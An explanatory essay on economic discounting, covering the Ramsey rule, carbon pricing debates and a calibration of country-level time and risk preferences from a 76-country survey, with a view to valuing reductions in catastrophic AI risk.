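# Globally surveyed time and risk preferences and the value of reducing catastrophic AI risk

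## How economists put a present value on a future loss

Discounting converts future gains and losses into their present value, the equivalent sum today. Governments discount when they compare the cost of a policy now with benefits that arrive decades later, and climate economists discount when they put a price on carbon emissions. The calculation depends on two preference parameters, one for impatience and one for risk aversion, and climate economists have mostly taken both from North American and European data. In *Towards a representative social cost of carbon*, Dong, Tol and Wang (2024) instead fitted them to survey answers from 76 countries and got a different carbon price. The same two parameters are needed to value the prevention of an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably large and permanent loss caused by AI. Basing them on the preferences of people worldwide, not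 only Western ones, could raise or lower the present value of averting such a catastrophe.

The methods for putting a present value on a future loss come from climate policy, where economists have developed them in the most detail and debated them the longest.

### The Ramsey rule

In an example from *Debating Climate Economics* (2019), £100 lent today at 3% interest becomes £103 in a year, so £103 a year from now has a present value of £100. Interest rates are a much less obvious guide over a century or more, and economists often derive the discount rate from assumptions about wellbeing instead. The standard formula is named after Frank Ramsey, a British mathematician who published a theory of saving in 1928.

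The derivation starts from a utility function, which converts a person's consumption c into wellbeing:

U(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), or ln(c) when η = 1

One more dollar of consumption then adds c^(−η) to wellbeing. The exponent η, called the elasticity of marginal utility, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. If η is 0, a dollar adds as much wellbeing for a rich person as for a poor one. If η is 1, it adds half as much for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much.

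Now let consumption grow at a steady rate g, so that c(t) = c(0)e^(gt), and let society multiply wellbeing t years ahead by e^(−ρt). Here ρ is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which wellbeing counts for less only because it comes later. A dollar in year t is worth e^(−ρt) × c(t)^(−η) in weighted wellbeing, and a dollar today is worth c(0)^(−η). Divide the first by the second:

e^(−ρt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(ρ+ηg)t)

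The value of a future dollar therefore shrinks at the yearly rate r = ρ + ηg, which is the Ramsey rule. The rule is exact when growth is continuous and a close approximation when growth is in yearly steps, which is how Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026) derive it in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*.

The two terms have different justifications. With a positive ρ, a person's wellbeing counts for less if that person lives later, however rich or poor they are. The term ηg reduces the weight of a future loss only because later people are expected to be richer and so to miss a lost dollar less. If consumption shrank, g would be negative, and a higher η would make future losses weigh more.

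In the standard model, η also measures risk aversion, because the curvature that makes a dollar matter less to the rich also makes a loss hurt more than an equal gain helps. Zito Guerriero and colleagues point out that these two roles have opposite effects on the value of preventing climate damage. In a growing economy, a higher η raises the discount rate, which lowers that value, but through risk aversion it also adds weight to the worst outcomes, which raises it. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), however, state in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* that the elasticity in their model describes trade-offs between years or generations, and that they do not use it to represent risk aversion. On their reading, a survey question about lotteries would not be evidence about η.

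### A loss 100 years away

If consumption grows by 1.3% a year, a $1 million loss 100 years from now will fall on people about 3.7 times as rich as people today.

Suppose first that ρ is 0.1% and η is 1, the values that the British economist Nicholas Stern chose for a 2006 government review of climate change. The discount rate is then 1.4%. Discounting for impatience leaves 90% of the loss's value, and discounting for the victims' greater wealth leaves 27% of that, so the present value is about $247,000.

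William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built the most widely used climate-economy model, has favoured a ρ of 1.5% and an η of 1.5, which give a discount rate of 3.45%. Discounting for impatience leaves 22% of the loss's value, and discounting for greater future wealth leaves 14% of that, so the present value is about $32,000. The earlier values of ρ and η gave a present value nearly eight times as large for the same loss to the same people. The difference in ρ accounts for a factor of about four and the difference in η for a factor of about two.

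### The social cost of carbon

Climate economists use this arithmetic to estimate the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They run a model of the economy and the climate twice, once with a little extra carbon dioxide, and calculate the difference in damage for each later year. They then discount these differences and add them up. A policy that avoids a tonne of emissions for less than this amount passes a cost-benefit test.

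The sum is so sensitive to the discount rate because carbon dioxide alters the climate for a very long time and economists expect the worst damage to come late. Small differences in a yearly rate compound over that span. Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite Kevin Rennert's team, who estimated the sum at $80 per tonne of carbon dioxide with a discount rate of 3% and $308, nearly four times as much, with a rate of 1.5%.

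Higher discount rates also go with lower carbon prices across the literature, though more loosely. Tol (2025), in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, collected estimates published between 1980 and 2023 and found a weighted mean of $207 per tonne of carbon ($207/tC), or about $56 per tonne of carbon dioxide after dividing by 3.67. In Tol's regression, each additional percentage point of pure time preference (ρ) goes with a price $112/tC lower, and each additional unit of η with a price $45/tC lower. The average ρ in the studies fell from 2.3% before 2000 to 1.5% after, enough to explain the rise in published prices over time. But ρ, η and the year of publication together account for only about a tenth of the variation between estimates. Although the discount rate can dominate the result within one model, much of the disagreement between models comes from other differences, including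 whether climate change slows economic growth or only reduces output.

### Ethics or markets

Economists have disagreed about how to choose ρ and η since at least the early 1990s, and their sharpest exchange followed Stern's review.

Stern set the parameters on ethical grounds, which economists call the prescriptive approach. A positive ρ discriminates against people by date of birth, and Stern accepted only one reason for it, that humanity might not exist to enjoy the benefits. His 0.1% is therefore an allowance for extinction. As Zito Guerriero and colleagues calculate, it corresponds to a 9.5% chance of extinction within 100 years, and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the same period would put ρ at about 0.18%. Even that high estimate raises the discount rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

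Nordhaus objected that the review's case for drastic action depended on this near-zero ρ. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), he imagined that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will destroy 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that, by the review's test, people today should pay 15% of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove it.

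The reason for this result matters for any very long-lasting loss. When η is 1, losing a fixed share of consumption reduces wellbeing by the same amount whether people are rich or poor. Economic growth therefore gives no reason to discount the loss, and only ρ is left. At 0.1% a year, ρ takes about seven centuries to halve the weight of a loss. With ρ at 1.5% a year, η at 1.5 and growth at 1.3%, preventing the wrinkle would justify spending less than 0.01% of a year's consumption, or a few billion dollars. Nordhaus found the $7 trillion absurd. A defender of Stern could answer that the loss in the example never ends, and that a small harm to everyone who lives after 2200 is a large harm. Kenneth Arrow thought the trouble with a zero ρ was that tiny benefits to endless future generations can justify very large sacrifices now.

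Nordhaus instead chose the parameters to match market behaviour, which is called the descriptive approach. Money not spent on cutting emissions can go into other investments, and if those investments earn more, later generations will be better off with the proceeds. Under this approach, ρ must equal r − ηg, where r is the market return and g is the growth rate, so a modeller who picks a low η must accept a high ρ. Stern had combined a low η with a ρ near zero, which gave a discount rate well below market returns.

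Choosing a discount rate from market data still requires judgement. Barrage and Nordhaus start from a risk-free return of 2% and a premium of 5% for the risk of investing in the economy at large. They judge that climate investments carry half of that risk, which gives a near-term rate of 4.5%, declining over time. A different judgement about the risk could have given any rate from 2% to 7%. Market-based carbon prices also shift whenever interest rates do. And using savers' behaviour to weigh the interests of people not yet born is an ethical choice, as critics have long argued.

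Dong and colleagues ran the best-known parameter choices through a single climate-economy model. These included the choices of Martin Weitzman, a third participant in the debate, and those implied by 2023 US government guidance. The table shows the resulting carbon prices, along with the discount rate and the present value of the $1 million loss described above, again assuming 1.3% growth.

| Parameter choice | ρ | η | Discount rate | $1 million lost in 100 years | Carbon price ($/tC) |
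|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern, 2006 | 0.1% | 1 | 1.4% | $247,000 | 48.8 |
| US guidance, 2023 (implied) | 0.3% | 1.3 | 2.0% | $137,000 | 30.9 |
| Nordhaus, 2014 | 1.5% | 1.5 | 3.5% | $32,000 | 15.8 |
| Nordhaus, 1992 | 3% | 1 | 4.3% | $14,000 | 15.4 |
| Weitzman, 2007 | 2% | 2 | 4.6% | $10,000 | 8.8 |

The carbon price falls by a factor of three between Stern's values and Nordhaus's 2014 values, while the value of the distant loss falls by a factor of eight. The price falls less because an extra tonne emitted does some of its damage within a few decades, when the discount rate matters less. Nordhaus's two pairs of values are quite different but produce almost the same carbon price, probably because the model assumes faster growth than 1.3%. At 3% growth, both pairs give a discount rate of 6%. All five prices are low compared with others in the literature, partly because the model assumes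 that societies become less vulnerable to climate change as they grow richer, so the ratios between the prices are more informative than their levels.

### Official practice in the United States

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructs federal agencies on discounting in Circular A-4. The 2003 version prescribed two rates, 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on investment. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a default of 2%. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the default rate was lower for effects further in the future, falling from 2% for effects up to 2079 to 1.1% for effects in the 2160s and early 2170s.

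President Trump ordered OMB to revoke that guidance and restore the 2003 text, and OMB did so on 12 February 2025. OMB's list of memoranda, which runs to June 2026, contains no later change to the circular. In April 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) returned the companion guidance on federal programmes to its 1992 version. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, a group that tracks edits to federal websites, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told staff in September 2025 to enter discount rates of 3% and 7% into its air-pollution software, whose built-in default was still 2%.

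The administration went further on carbon. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported that the Biden-era price had been $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas damage except where the law plainly requires it, and expected such cases to be "few to none". Clark cited several uncertainties as grounds, including the choice of discount rate. In the remaining cases, agencies are to follow the 2003 circular as far as the law permits.

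Circular A-4 covers regulation in general, so an agency assessing a rule on AI would also start from discount rates of 3% and 7%. At 2%, a $1 million loss a century from now has a present value of about $135,000. At 3% it is $50,000, and at 7% it is roughly $900.

### Whose preferences

Almost all the participants in this debate have come from a few rich countries. Dong and colleagues sorted 323 papers on the social cost of carbon by the country where the authors worked. The United States accounted for 46% and the United Kingdom for 20%. None came from Africa or Latin America, and the only non-Western countries in the count were three in East Asia. Tol found that the ten most prolific authors account for almost half of the literature.

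A narrow authorship does not prove that the estimates are skewed. Tol compared authors from different countries and found no significant differences in the carbon prices they report. But the comparison cannot include countries with no authors, and researchers elsewhere may copy the assumptions of the field's leaders. There is little reason to expect a Kenyan economist to read the climate data differently from a British one, but more reason to expect their attitudes to the future to differ. Those attitudes enter the calculation through ρ and η.

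### The value of a statistical life

The examples so far involve lost consumption, but an AI catastrophe would above all kill people. Economists price the risk of death with the value of a statistical life: the money people will give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If each of 10,000 people would pay $500 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $5 million. This value applies to small risks and is not a sum anyone has agreed to accept for certain death. Because richer people can pay more, the method gives their deaths more weight. Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite a calculation by Daniel Bressler in which one death in Ireland counts as much as 76 in Niger, and in which valuing all lives at the world average instead raises the social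 cost of carbon from $237 to $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The EPA's 2023 carbon price used values that vary with income.

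## How survey answers from 76 countries become discounting parameters

To replace Western values of ρ and η with global ones, economists need comparable data on patience and risk-taking from many countries. The largest such dataset is the Global Preference Survey, which Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) presented in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*. It covers about 80,000 people in 76 countries, which together hold about 90% of the world's population. Respondents answered a few short questions about money and about themselves, and Dong and colleagues later converted the answers into values of ρ and η using a separate survey of economists. Depending on the conversion, the average country's ρ ranges from 1.1% to 3.3%.

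### The sample

The polling company Gallup asked the questions in 2012 as part of its yearly World Poll. Falk's team picked countries from every continent and with a wide range of incomes and cultures: 25 in Europe, 22 in Asia and the Pacific, 15 in the Americas and 14 in Africa. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 residents aged 15 or over in a typical country, and about 2,500 each in China and India. It did most interviews face to face, but also used the telephone in 18 countries. It supplied weights that make each national sample match the population by age, sex and, where reliable figures exist, education or social status.

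Some samples do not cover the whole adult population. In the United Arab Emirates, Gallup interviewed only Emiratis and Arab expatriates, which left out more than half of adults. In several other countries, interviewers avoided remote or dangerous regions.

Before the main survey, Gallup tried the questions on more than 220 people in 22 countries. Some Muslim participants disliked the word "lottery", so the team changed it to "draw". People who had lived through high inflation said they would always take money now, so the team added an instruction to assume stable prices. The team also scaled the sums to each country's median income, so the stakes would mean roughly the same to a household in Malawi as to one in Germany.

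### The questions

Two questions measured patience. One asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how willing they were to give up something today to benefit more later. The other was a series of five choices, which the online appendix to Falk's team's *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* lists in euros. The first is between €100 today and €154 in twelve months. If the respondent takes the €100, the interviewer raises the later payment to €185; if the respondent prefers to wait, the interviewer lowers it to €125. Three more rounds narrow the range and sort people into 32 groups ordered by patience. The most patient group will wait a year for €103, and the least patient will not wait even for €215.

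The risk questions had the same structure. People rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then made five choices between a certain payment and a draw with equal chances of €300 and nothing. The certain payment started at €160, then fell to €80 for those who took it and rose to €240 for those who chose the draw. Since the draw pays €150 on average, anyone who chose it over a certain €160 accepted a lower average payment for the chance of winning €300.

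Falk's team chose these questions by experiment. They had 409 German undergraduates make choices about time and risk for real money, then answer a long list of candidate survey questions. They kept the questions that together best predicted the paid choices and used a regression to set their weights. The five choices make up 71% of the patience score and the general question 29%. For risk-taking, the five choices make up 47% and the general question 53%. The team then rescaled both scores so that the average respondent worldwide scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A respondent with a patience score of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation more patient than average.

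An experiment on German students cannot show that the questions work equally well in Rwanda or Bolivia. Falk and colleagues offer some further evidence by showing that, in almost every country, people with higher patience scores are more likely to save and have more education, and people with higher risk scores are more likely to smoke or to work for themselves. But individual answers can be very noisy. In Vietnam, according to the appendix, 118 of the 1,000 respondents reached the last step of the risk series by repeatedly choosing the draw. This meant preferring a 50% chance of the prize to the whole prize for certain, which no sensible attitude to risk can explain. Averaging over 1,000 people removes random mistakes but not a misunderstanding that is more common in some countries than in others.

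Average scores differ widely between regions. For patience, the United States, Canada and Australia average 0.73, Western Europe 0.49, sub-Saharan Africa −0.16 and South America −0.21. Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest regional average for risk-taking, at 0.34. But differences between countries account for only 13.5% of the variation in patience and 9% of the variation in risk-taking, and the rest is among people within the same country.

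### Why a score is not a discount rate

Taken literally, answers to the patience questions imply discount rates too high for any government to use in planning a railway, let alone a climate policy. Someone who is indifferent between €100 now and €154 in a year is discounting at 54% a year. At that rate, a $1 million loss a century from now has a present value of less than a trillionth of a dollar. Many respondents were even more impatient. In Vietnam, 676 out of 1,000 took the immediate payment even when waiting a year would have brought them 85% more.

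The series is also too coarse at the patient end to distinguish people who discount at Stern's ρ of 0.1% a year from those who discount at Nordhaus's 1.5%. Everyone who would wait for €103 falls into the same top group, whether they discount at 0.1% or at 2.5%.

Turning the risk answers into a value of η is even harder. Suppose a person is indifferent between €120 for certain and the 50% chance of €300. If the person considers only the prize money, the utility function gives

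120^(1−η) = 0.5 × 300^(1−η)

and η is about 0.24. If the person instead thinks of the prize as an addition to €20,000 of yearly consumption, the same choice implies an η of about 55. A few hundred euros hardly change that person's standard of living, so only an extreme curvature could make the gamble unattractive. The survey contains no information about which of these calculations, if either, people had in mind.

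Dong and colleagues therefore use the scores only to place countries relative to one another. They take the numerical values from economists.

### Matching countries to economists

The economists' answers come from *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018), a survey of more than 200 academics who had published on discounting. Respondents imagined advising an international governmental organisation on projects that affect later generations. Each recommended one value for ρ and one for η, as global averages over more than 100 years. The most common answer for ρ was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%.

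Dong and colleagues used the answers of 181 of these economists and lined up the two surveys near their extremes. A country at the 95th percentile of patience, with a score of 0.68, gets the economists' 5th-percentile value of ρ, which is zero. A country at the 5th percentile of patience, with a score of −0.43, gets their 95th-percentile value, 4%. The line between these points drops by 4 percentage points over 1.11 points of patience, so its slope is −3.60:

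ρ = 2.46 − 3.60 × patience score

The same procedure for risk gives

η = 1.77 − 2.87 × risk-taking score

Dong and colleagues replace any negative number a formula gives with zero. They matched the surveys near the ends so that 90% of the values would fall between two known points.

China has a patience score of about 0.40, so its ρ is 2.46 − 3.60 × 0.40 = 1.02%. Its risk-taking score is about −0.02, almost exactly the world average, which gives an η of 1.83. The United States has a patience score of about 0.81, so the formula gives a ρ of −0.46%, which the cut-off raises to zero.

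The table lists the results for ten countries. The last column applies the Ramsey rule with growth of 1.3% a year, as in the earlier examples.

| Country | ρ | η | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.00% | 1.44 | 1.9% |
| United Kingdom | 0.53% | 1.63 | 2.6% |
| China | 1.02% | 1.83 | 3.4% |
| Japan | 2.07% | 2.79 | 5.7% |
| South Africa | 2.25% | 0.00 | 2.3% |
| India | 2.85% | 2.56 | 6.2% |
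| Nigeria | 3.18% | 0.66 | 4.0% |
| Brazil | 3.39% | 2.49 | 6.6% |
| Portugal | 3.58% | 4.05 | 8.8% |
| Nicaragua | 4.66% | 3.34 | 9.0% |
| Mean of 76 countries | 2.51% | 1.75 | 4.8% |
| Mean weighted by population | 2.24% | 1.95 | 4.8% |

Differences between countries in ρ and η often have opposing effects on their discount rates. South Africa's ρ is four times the United Kingdom's, yet its discount rate is lower because its η is zero. South Africans reported an unusual willingness to take risks, and the cut-off set their η to zero. That value implies that a dollar matters as much to the rich as to the poor, though South Africans never said so. Botswana, Ghana and Saudi Arabia also get an η of zero, and Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden, like the United States, get a ρ of zero.

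Weighting the countries by population lowers the mean ρ slightly and raises the mean η. In Dong and colleagues' own country values, the populous countries are, on average, a little more patient and more averse to risk, contrary to their statement that more populous nations tend to be more impatient.

The appendix to the paper (published in a journal in 2024 as *Towards a social cost of carbon with national characteristics*) lists the economists' 95th percentile for η as 4, which does not fit the rest of the calibration. At the matching risk-taking score of −0.43, the published formula gives 1.77 + 2.87 × 0.43 = 3.0. The country values follow the formula, and only four of the 76 exceed 3. An alternative calibration in the same appendix, which uses different cultural data, also lists 4 but fits 3 better. Most likely the calculation used 3 and the 4 is a misprint. If 4 is correct and the formula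 is wrong, the mean η should be about 2.3, and the mean discount rate in the table would rise from 4.8% to 5.5%.

### Other ways to draw the line

Dong and colleagues tested several alternatives, and the averages moved a long way. Each cell below gives ρ followed by η.

| Calibration | Mean of 76 countries | United States | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 2.51%, 1.75 | 0.00%, 1.44 | 2.85%, 2.56 | 3.18%, 0.66 |
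| Population-weighted matching | 3.34%, 2.97 | 0.00%, 2.21 | 3.78%, 4.69 | 4.20%, 0.50 |
| Europe and North America only | 2.81%, 0.79 | 0.36%, 0.36 | 3.12%, 1.49 | 3.39%, 0.00 |
| Published national rates | 1.07%, 1.42 | 0.90%, 1.43 | 1.30%, 1.64 | 1.07%, 1.37 |

With 1.3% growth, the mean parameters in these four versions give discount rates of 4.8%, 7.2%, 3.8% and 2.9%.

The population-weighted version tries to correct for where the economists live, since 93% of those surveyed were in North America or Europe, which have 14% of the world's people. Dong and colleagues reweighted the economists to match the world's population, and weighted the country scores by population as well. This gives 86% of the weight to the 7% of economists from everywhere else, or about 13 people. Each of them counts roughly 90 times as much as a North American economist. The economists' 95th percentile for ρ rises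 from 4% to 5%, which accounts for most of the increase in the average country's ρ, since the patience scores at the two matching points hardly change. Thirteen economists are too few to represent professional opinion in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and those who publish on discounting there may be no more typical of their countries than Western economists are of theirs.

Restricting the comparison to Europe and North America avoids that problem, because the economists and countries used to fit the line then come from the same regions. But Dong and colleagues apply this line to all 76 countries, which means extrapolating far beyond the data used to fit it. Western countries vary little in their willingness to take risks, and 15 countries elsewhere, including Kenya, Iran and the Philippines, score so much higher that the line gives them an η of zero.

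The third alternative does not use the economists' survey. Dong and colleagues collected discount rates that other researchers had proposed for particular countries, then estimated the rest with a regression on the survey scores. In that regression, one standard deviation of patience changes ρ by only 0.03 percentage points, so every country without a published value ends up close to 1.07%.

This could mean that the survey scores have nothing to do with social discount rates, but it is at least as likely to reflect how the published rates were chosen. Many of them were never measurements of impatience. One study, by Mark Moore, Anthony Boardman and Aidan Vining, uses a ρ of 1% for all 17 Latin American countries it covers, and other researchers base ρ on the death rate. If national experts copy a convention, their figures will be similar even if people in their countries differ widely in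 impatience.

The results also depend on whether the line is applied to countries or to people. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, calculated parameters for 79,273 individual respondents and found a mean ρ of 3.4% and a mean η of 2.2, both higher than the country averages. The cut-off at zero explains at least part of the gap. Anyone with a patience score above 0.68 gets a ρ of zero, however patient they are, while the least patient respondents get a ρ of about 7%. Individuals vary much more than national averages do, so the cut-off affects many more of them and raises the mean. It also accounts for much of the roughly 6% of respondents whose calibrated discount rate is zero. These respondents were patient and willing to take risks by the survey's standards, but they weren't asked whether the future should count as much as the present.

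### Where the level comes from

In all the versions that use the economists' survey, the Global Preference Survey determines how patient countries are relative to each other, while the economists' answers determine how large those differences are in percentage points. If every economist had recommended a ρ one point higher, the calibrated ρ of almost every country would also be one point higher, even if the respondents in those countries had given the same answers. The project aimed to replace Western values with global ones, but the level of the new values still comes from experts who mostly live in the West.

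The average country has a ρ of 2.5%, while the average economist recommended 1.1%, but this gap doesn't show that ordinary people are more impatient than experts. The calibration makes both groups cover the same range, from zero to 4%, so their averages differ because of how each group is spread within it. Most economists are close to zero, with a minority at much higher rates, whereas most countries are towards the impatient end, with a few very patient ones. The calibration preserves this difference because it converts patience scores to ρ along a straight line. If Dong and colleagues had instead matched the groups at every percentile, the median country would have received the median economist's 0.5%, and the average country would have ended up close to 1.1%. The survey data are compatible with either method, since the patience score has no natural unit.

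The gaps between countries also depend on a questionable choice to set the spread of national averages equal to the spread of individual economists' opinions. Averages always vary less than the individuals behind them. If Dong and colleagues had instead matched individual respondents to individual economists, and if patience scores follow a bell curve, the middle 90% of respondents would span about 3.3 standard deviations, and the slope of the line would be about 1.2 instead of 3.6. The gap in ρ between the United States and Nicaragua would then shrink from 4.7 percentage points to about 1.7.

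The economists might object to this use of their answers. Drupp and colleagues also asked them which overall discount rate they would recommend, and most recommended a different rate from the one their own ρ, η and growth forecast imply under the Ramsey rule. Their median recommendation was 2%, and 92% were comfortable with a rate somewhere between 1% and 3%. The average country's 4.8% is well above that range, even though it uses the same economists' parameters.

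The ranking of countries has better support than the level, but other surveys do not always match it. As a check, Dong and colleagues used data that the psychologist Geert Hofstede collected, mostly from IBM employees. Hofstede's measure of long-term orientation correlates at only 0.29 with the patience scores, and it makes people in China and India look extraordinarily patient. Falk and colleagues compared their scores with the World Values Survey, which asks whether children should learn thrift, and found no significant correlation. Falk and colleagues have good reasons to prefer their own measure. Hofstede's samples are unrepresentative, and one of the four questions behind long-term orientation is about national pride. The Global Preference Survey also predicts national income better than either alternative.

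Dong and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that the economists, who answered the right questions, do not represent the world. The survey respondents do, but they were asked about their own money over a single year. To combine the two sources, Dong and colleagues assume that people who are impatient in their private affairs are also impatient on behalf of society, an assumption they find reasonable but cannot test.

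## Whether personal choices about money should guide public decisions about catastrophe

A government deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe has to weigh everyone's lives over several decades, not one person's money over a year. Values of ρ and η based on the Global Preference Survey could mislead the government if respondents' answers reflect something other than impatience and dislike of risk. Even an accurate measure of impatience could be the wrong guide, because the decision affects many people who had no part in it.

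### Taking experimental discount rates literally

Economists have measured impatience in experiments since the 1970s, and the rates they report are far above any in the climate debate. *Individual Discount Rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2021) collected 927 estimates from 56 published studies. The mean was 80% a year and the median 37%, with estimates ranging from −40% to 1,370%.

The mean is probably too high. A researcher who finds a negative discount rate is likely to suspect a mistake and leave the result out, while a rate of 200% seems merely surprising. After correcting for this, Matousek and colleagues got estimates of the mean ranging from 15% to 33%, and settled on 33%. They acknowledge that negative rates may be scarce for another reason, since many experimenters only ever offered more money later, which gave participants no way to show a negative rate.

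The table applies some of these rates to a $1 million harm.

| Yearly discount rate | Harm in 10 years | Harm in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (uncorrected mean) | $2,800 | practically zero |
| 33% (corrected mean) | $58,000 | less than a millionth of a dollar |
| 15% (lowest corrected mean) | $247,000 | $0.85 |
| 5% (typical of macroeconomic models) | $614,000 | $7,600 |
| 33% in the first year, then falling | $233,000 | $29,000 |

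A government that discounted the future at a constant 33% a year would refuse to spend $60,000 today to prevent a certain loss of $1 million in ten years. Applied to lives, the same rate makes one death now as bad as 17 deaths ten years from now. Savers as a group do not discount the future this steeply. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Paradox of Doom* that macroeconomic models, which should be consistent with interest rates and the growth of capital, typically use a rate of around 5%. They suggest that individual preferences may not add up to a national one in any simple way.

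The last row of the table shows hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls as the delay gets longer. A common version gives a payment k years away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.33k), while constant discounting gives it 1/1.33^k. The two weights are equal at one year, but the hyperbolic weight is about four times larger at ten years and about 70 billion times larger at a century. Falk's team offered only one delay, so we cannot tell from their data which formula describes people better.

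In *How time preferences differ*, Wang, Rieger and Hens (2016) found the hyperbolic pattern in all 53 countries they surveyed. Answers varied more over short delays than over long ones, which suggests that a one-year choice exaggerates how much countries differ over decades. Yet Dong and colleagues calibrated a ρ for Nicaragua that stays 4.7 percentage points above that of the United States however distant the harm.

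### Losses and larger sums

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, gave 13,629 people in 61 countries a wider range of choices. Participants first chose between about 10% of a typical household's monthly income now and a sum one-tenth larger in a year ($500 or $550 for Americans). Those who took the money now were then offered more to wait, up to $750, and those who waited were offered less. Later questions covered payments people would have to make, sums ten times as large, and other delays. The team used all the answers to score each person from 0, for always making the patient choice, to 19. National averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, but differences between countries explained at most 20% of the variation.

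These samples are worse than Gallup's. The team recruited mostly unpaid volunteers online, who tended to be younger and better educated than other people in their countries, and discarded almost half of the responses for failing quality checks. The range of questions partly makes up for this. About 40% of participants discounted gains more heavily than losses. For example, they might take $500 now over $550 in a year, but also pay $500 now rather than $550 in a year. And 14% became more patient when the sums were larger.

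Falk's team asked only about fairly small gains. A catastrophe would be a very large loss, so people would probably discount it less than the patience scores suggest. But it would also be a loss of life, and Matousek and colleagues found that people are less patient when the choice concerns health, which suggests they would discount it more. Cheung, Tymula and Wang estimated in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* that people mark down money by about 6% merely for not being immediate, on top of ordinary discounting, and other rewards by 25%.

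### What can look like impatience

The Global Preference Survey's first choice about time is between €100 today and €154 in a year. Even a person with no impatience could have several reasons to take the €100.

If prices rise by 54% in a year, the two sums buy the same amount. Ruggeri and colleagues found that people in countries with very high inflation discounted future gains especially steeply. The instruction to assume stable prices may not fully correct for this, because people used to spending money before it loses value could take the early payment out of habit.

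Distrust has a similar effect. Someone who thinks they have only a 65% chance of receiving the later payment should be indifferent between the two offers. Experimenters often deal with this by delaying both payments, for example by one month and thirteen months, so that neither seems safer, but Falk's team made the earlier payment immediate. Ruggeri and colleagues cite research in which people in poorer countries had less trust in institutions and discounted most steeply.

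Poverty and debt also affect these choices. A person who owes money at 60% interest does better by taking the €100 and repaying some of the debt. In Ruggeri and colleagues' data, people with more savings were more patient, except for the very richest. A person's income relative to the national median made no significant difference to the score, but the country's output per head and inequality did. People may be responding to the economy around them, though differences in national culture could also explain this result.

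The calibration may also count expected growth twice. Someone who expects to be richer soon has reason to want money earlier even with a ρ of zero, and the term ηg already accounts for this. With an η of 2 and income rising by 7% a year, ηg is 14% a year. Dong and colleagues treat the whole patience score as a measure of ρ, then add ηg to get the discount rate. The ρ they assign to respondents in a fast-growing economy may therefore already include some of the effect of expected growth.

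Finally, people may not live to collect. Growiec and Prettner analyse this with a model in which each year brings a probability m that a given person dies and a probability M that humanity does. A selfish person with no other reason to discount gives year t a weight of

(1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t

which amounts to a discount rate of roughly m + M. A family line in which births make up for deaths discounts only at M, since someone will be there to consume as long as humanity survives. Society is like the family line in this respect. A respondent with a 1% chance of dying in the coming year therefore has a percentage point of impatience that a government has no reason to share. That is trivial next to an experimental rate of 33%, but it is a large part of the average country's calibrated ρ of 2.5%.

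Researchers who compare the surveys are more confident in them. *Universal Time Preference* (Rieger, Hens and Wang, 2021) combined several measures of patience for 117 countries and regions and found that the measures correlate strongly and share a common factor. *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (2026), by Becker, Borner and colleagues, some of whom produced the Global Preference Survey, reports broadly similar patterns across data sets, with some systematic differences by method. According to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a blog article on their work, the stability of the country rankings means that the differences between countries are genuine.

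Agreement between surveys shows that the measured differences between countries are more than noise. But it cannot rule out inflation, debt and distrust as causes, because these would affect every survey of choices about money. Rieger and colleagues found that their common factor predicts countries' credit ratings. We would expect this if patient nations manage their finances well, but equally if respondents are sensibly estimating how likely they are to be paid.

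### Attitudes to risk

The risk answers have a different weakness as a source for η. In *All over the map*, l'Haridon and Vieider (2019) ran hour-long experiments for real money with 2,939 students in 30 countries. Each student made choices involving 28 gambles, some for gains and some for losses, with probabilities of one in eight or higher. Most of the gambles had at most about €20 at stake. Students in poorer countries took more risks on average, in line with the high risk-taking scores in sub-Saharan Africa.

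In every country, the students' willingness to gamble for a gain fell as the probability of winning rose. A single number for risk aversion cannot produce this pattern, so l'Haridon and Vieider used a formula in which people distort probabilities:

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

If α and β are both 1, w(p) equals p and there is no distortion. If α is 0.65 and β is 1, a 1% chance gets a weight of nearly 7% and a 50% chance gets a weight of 45%. Falk's team used only 50% chances of a gain, where the distortion is small. An AI catastrophe is a loss and may be much less likely, so the survey answers don't show how people would weight that risk.

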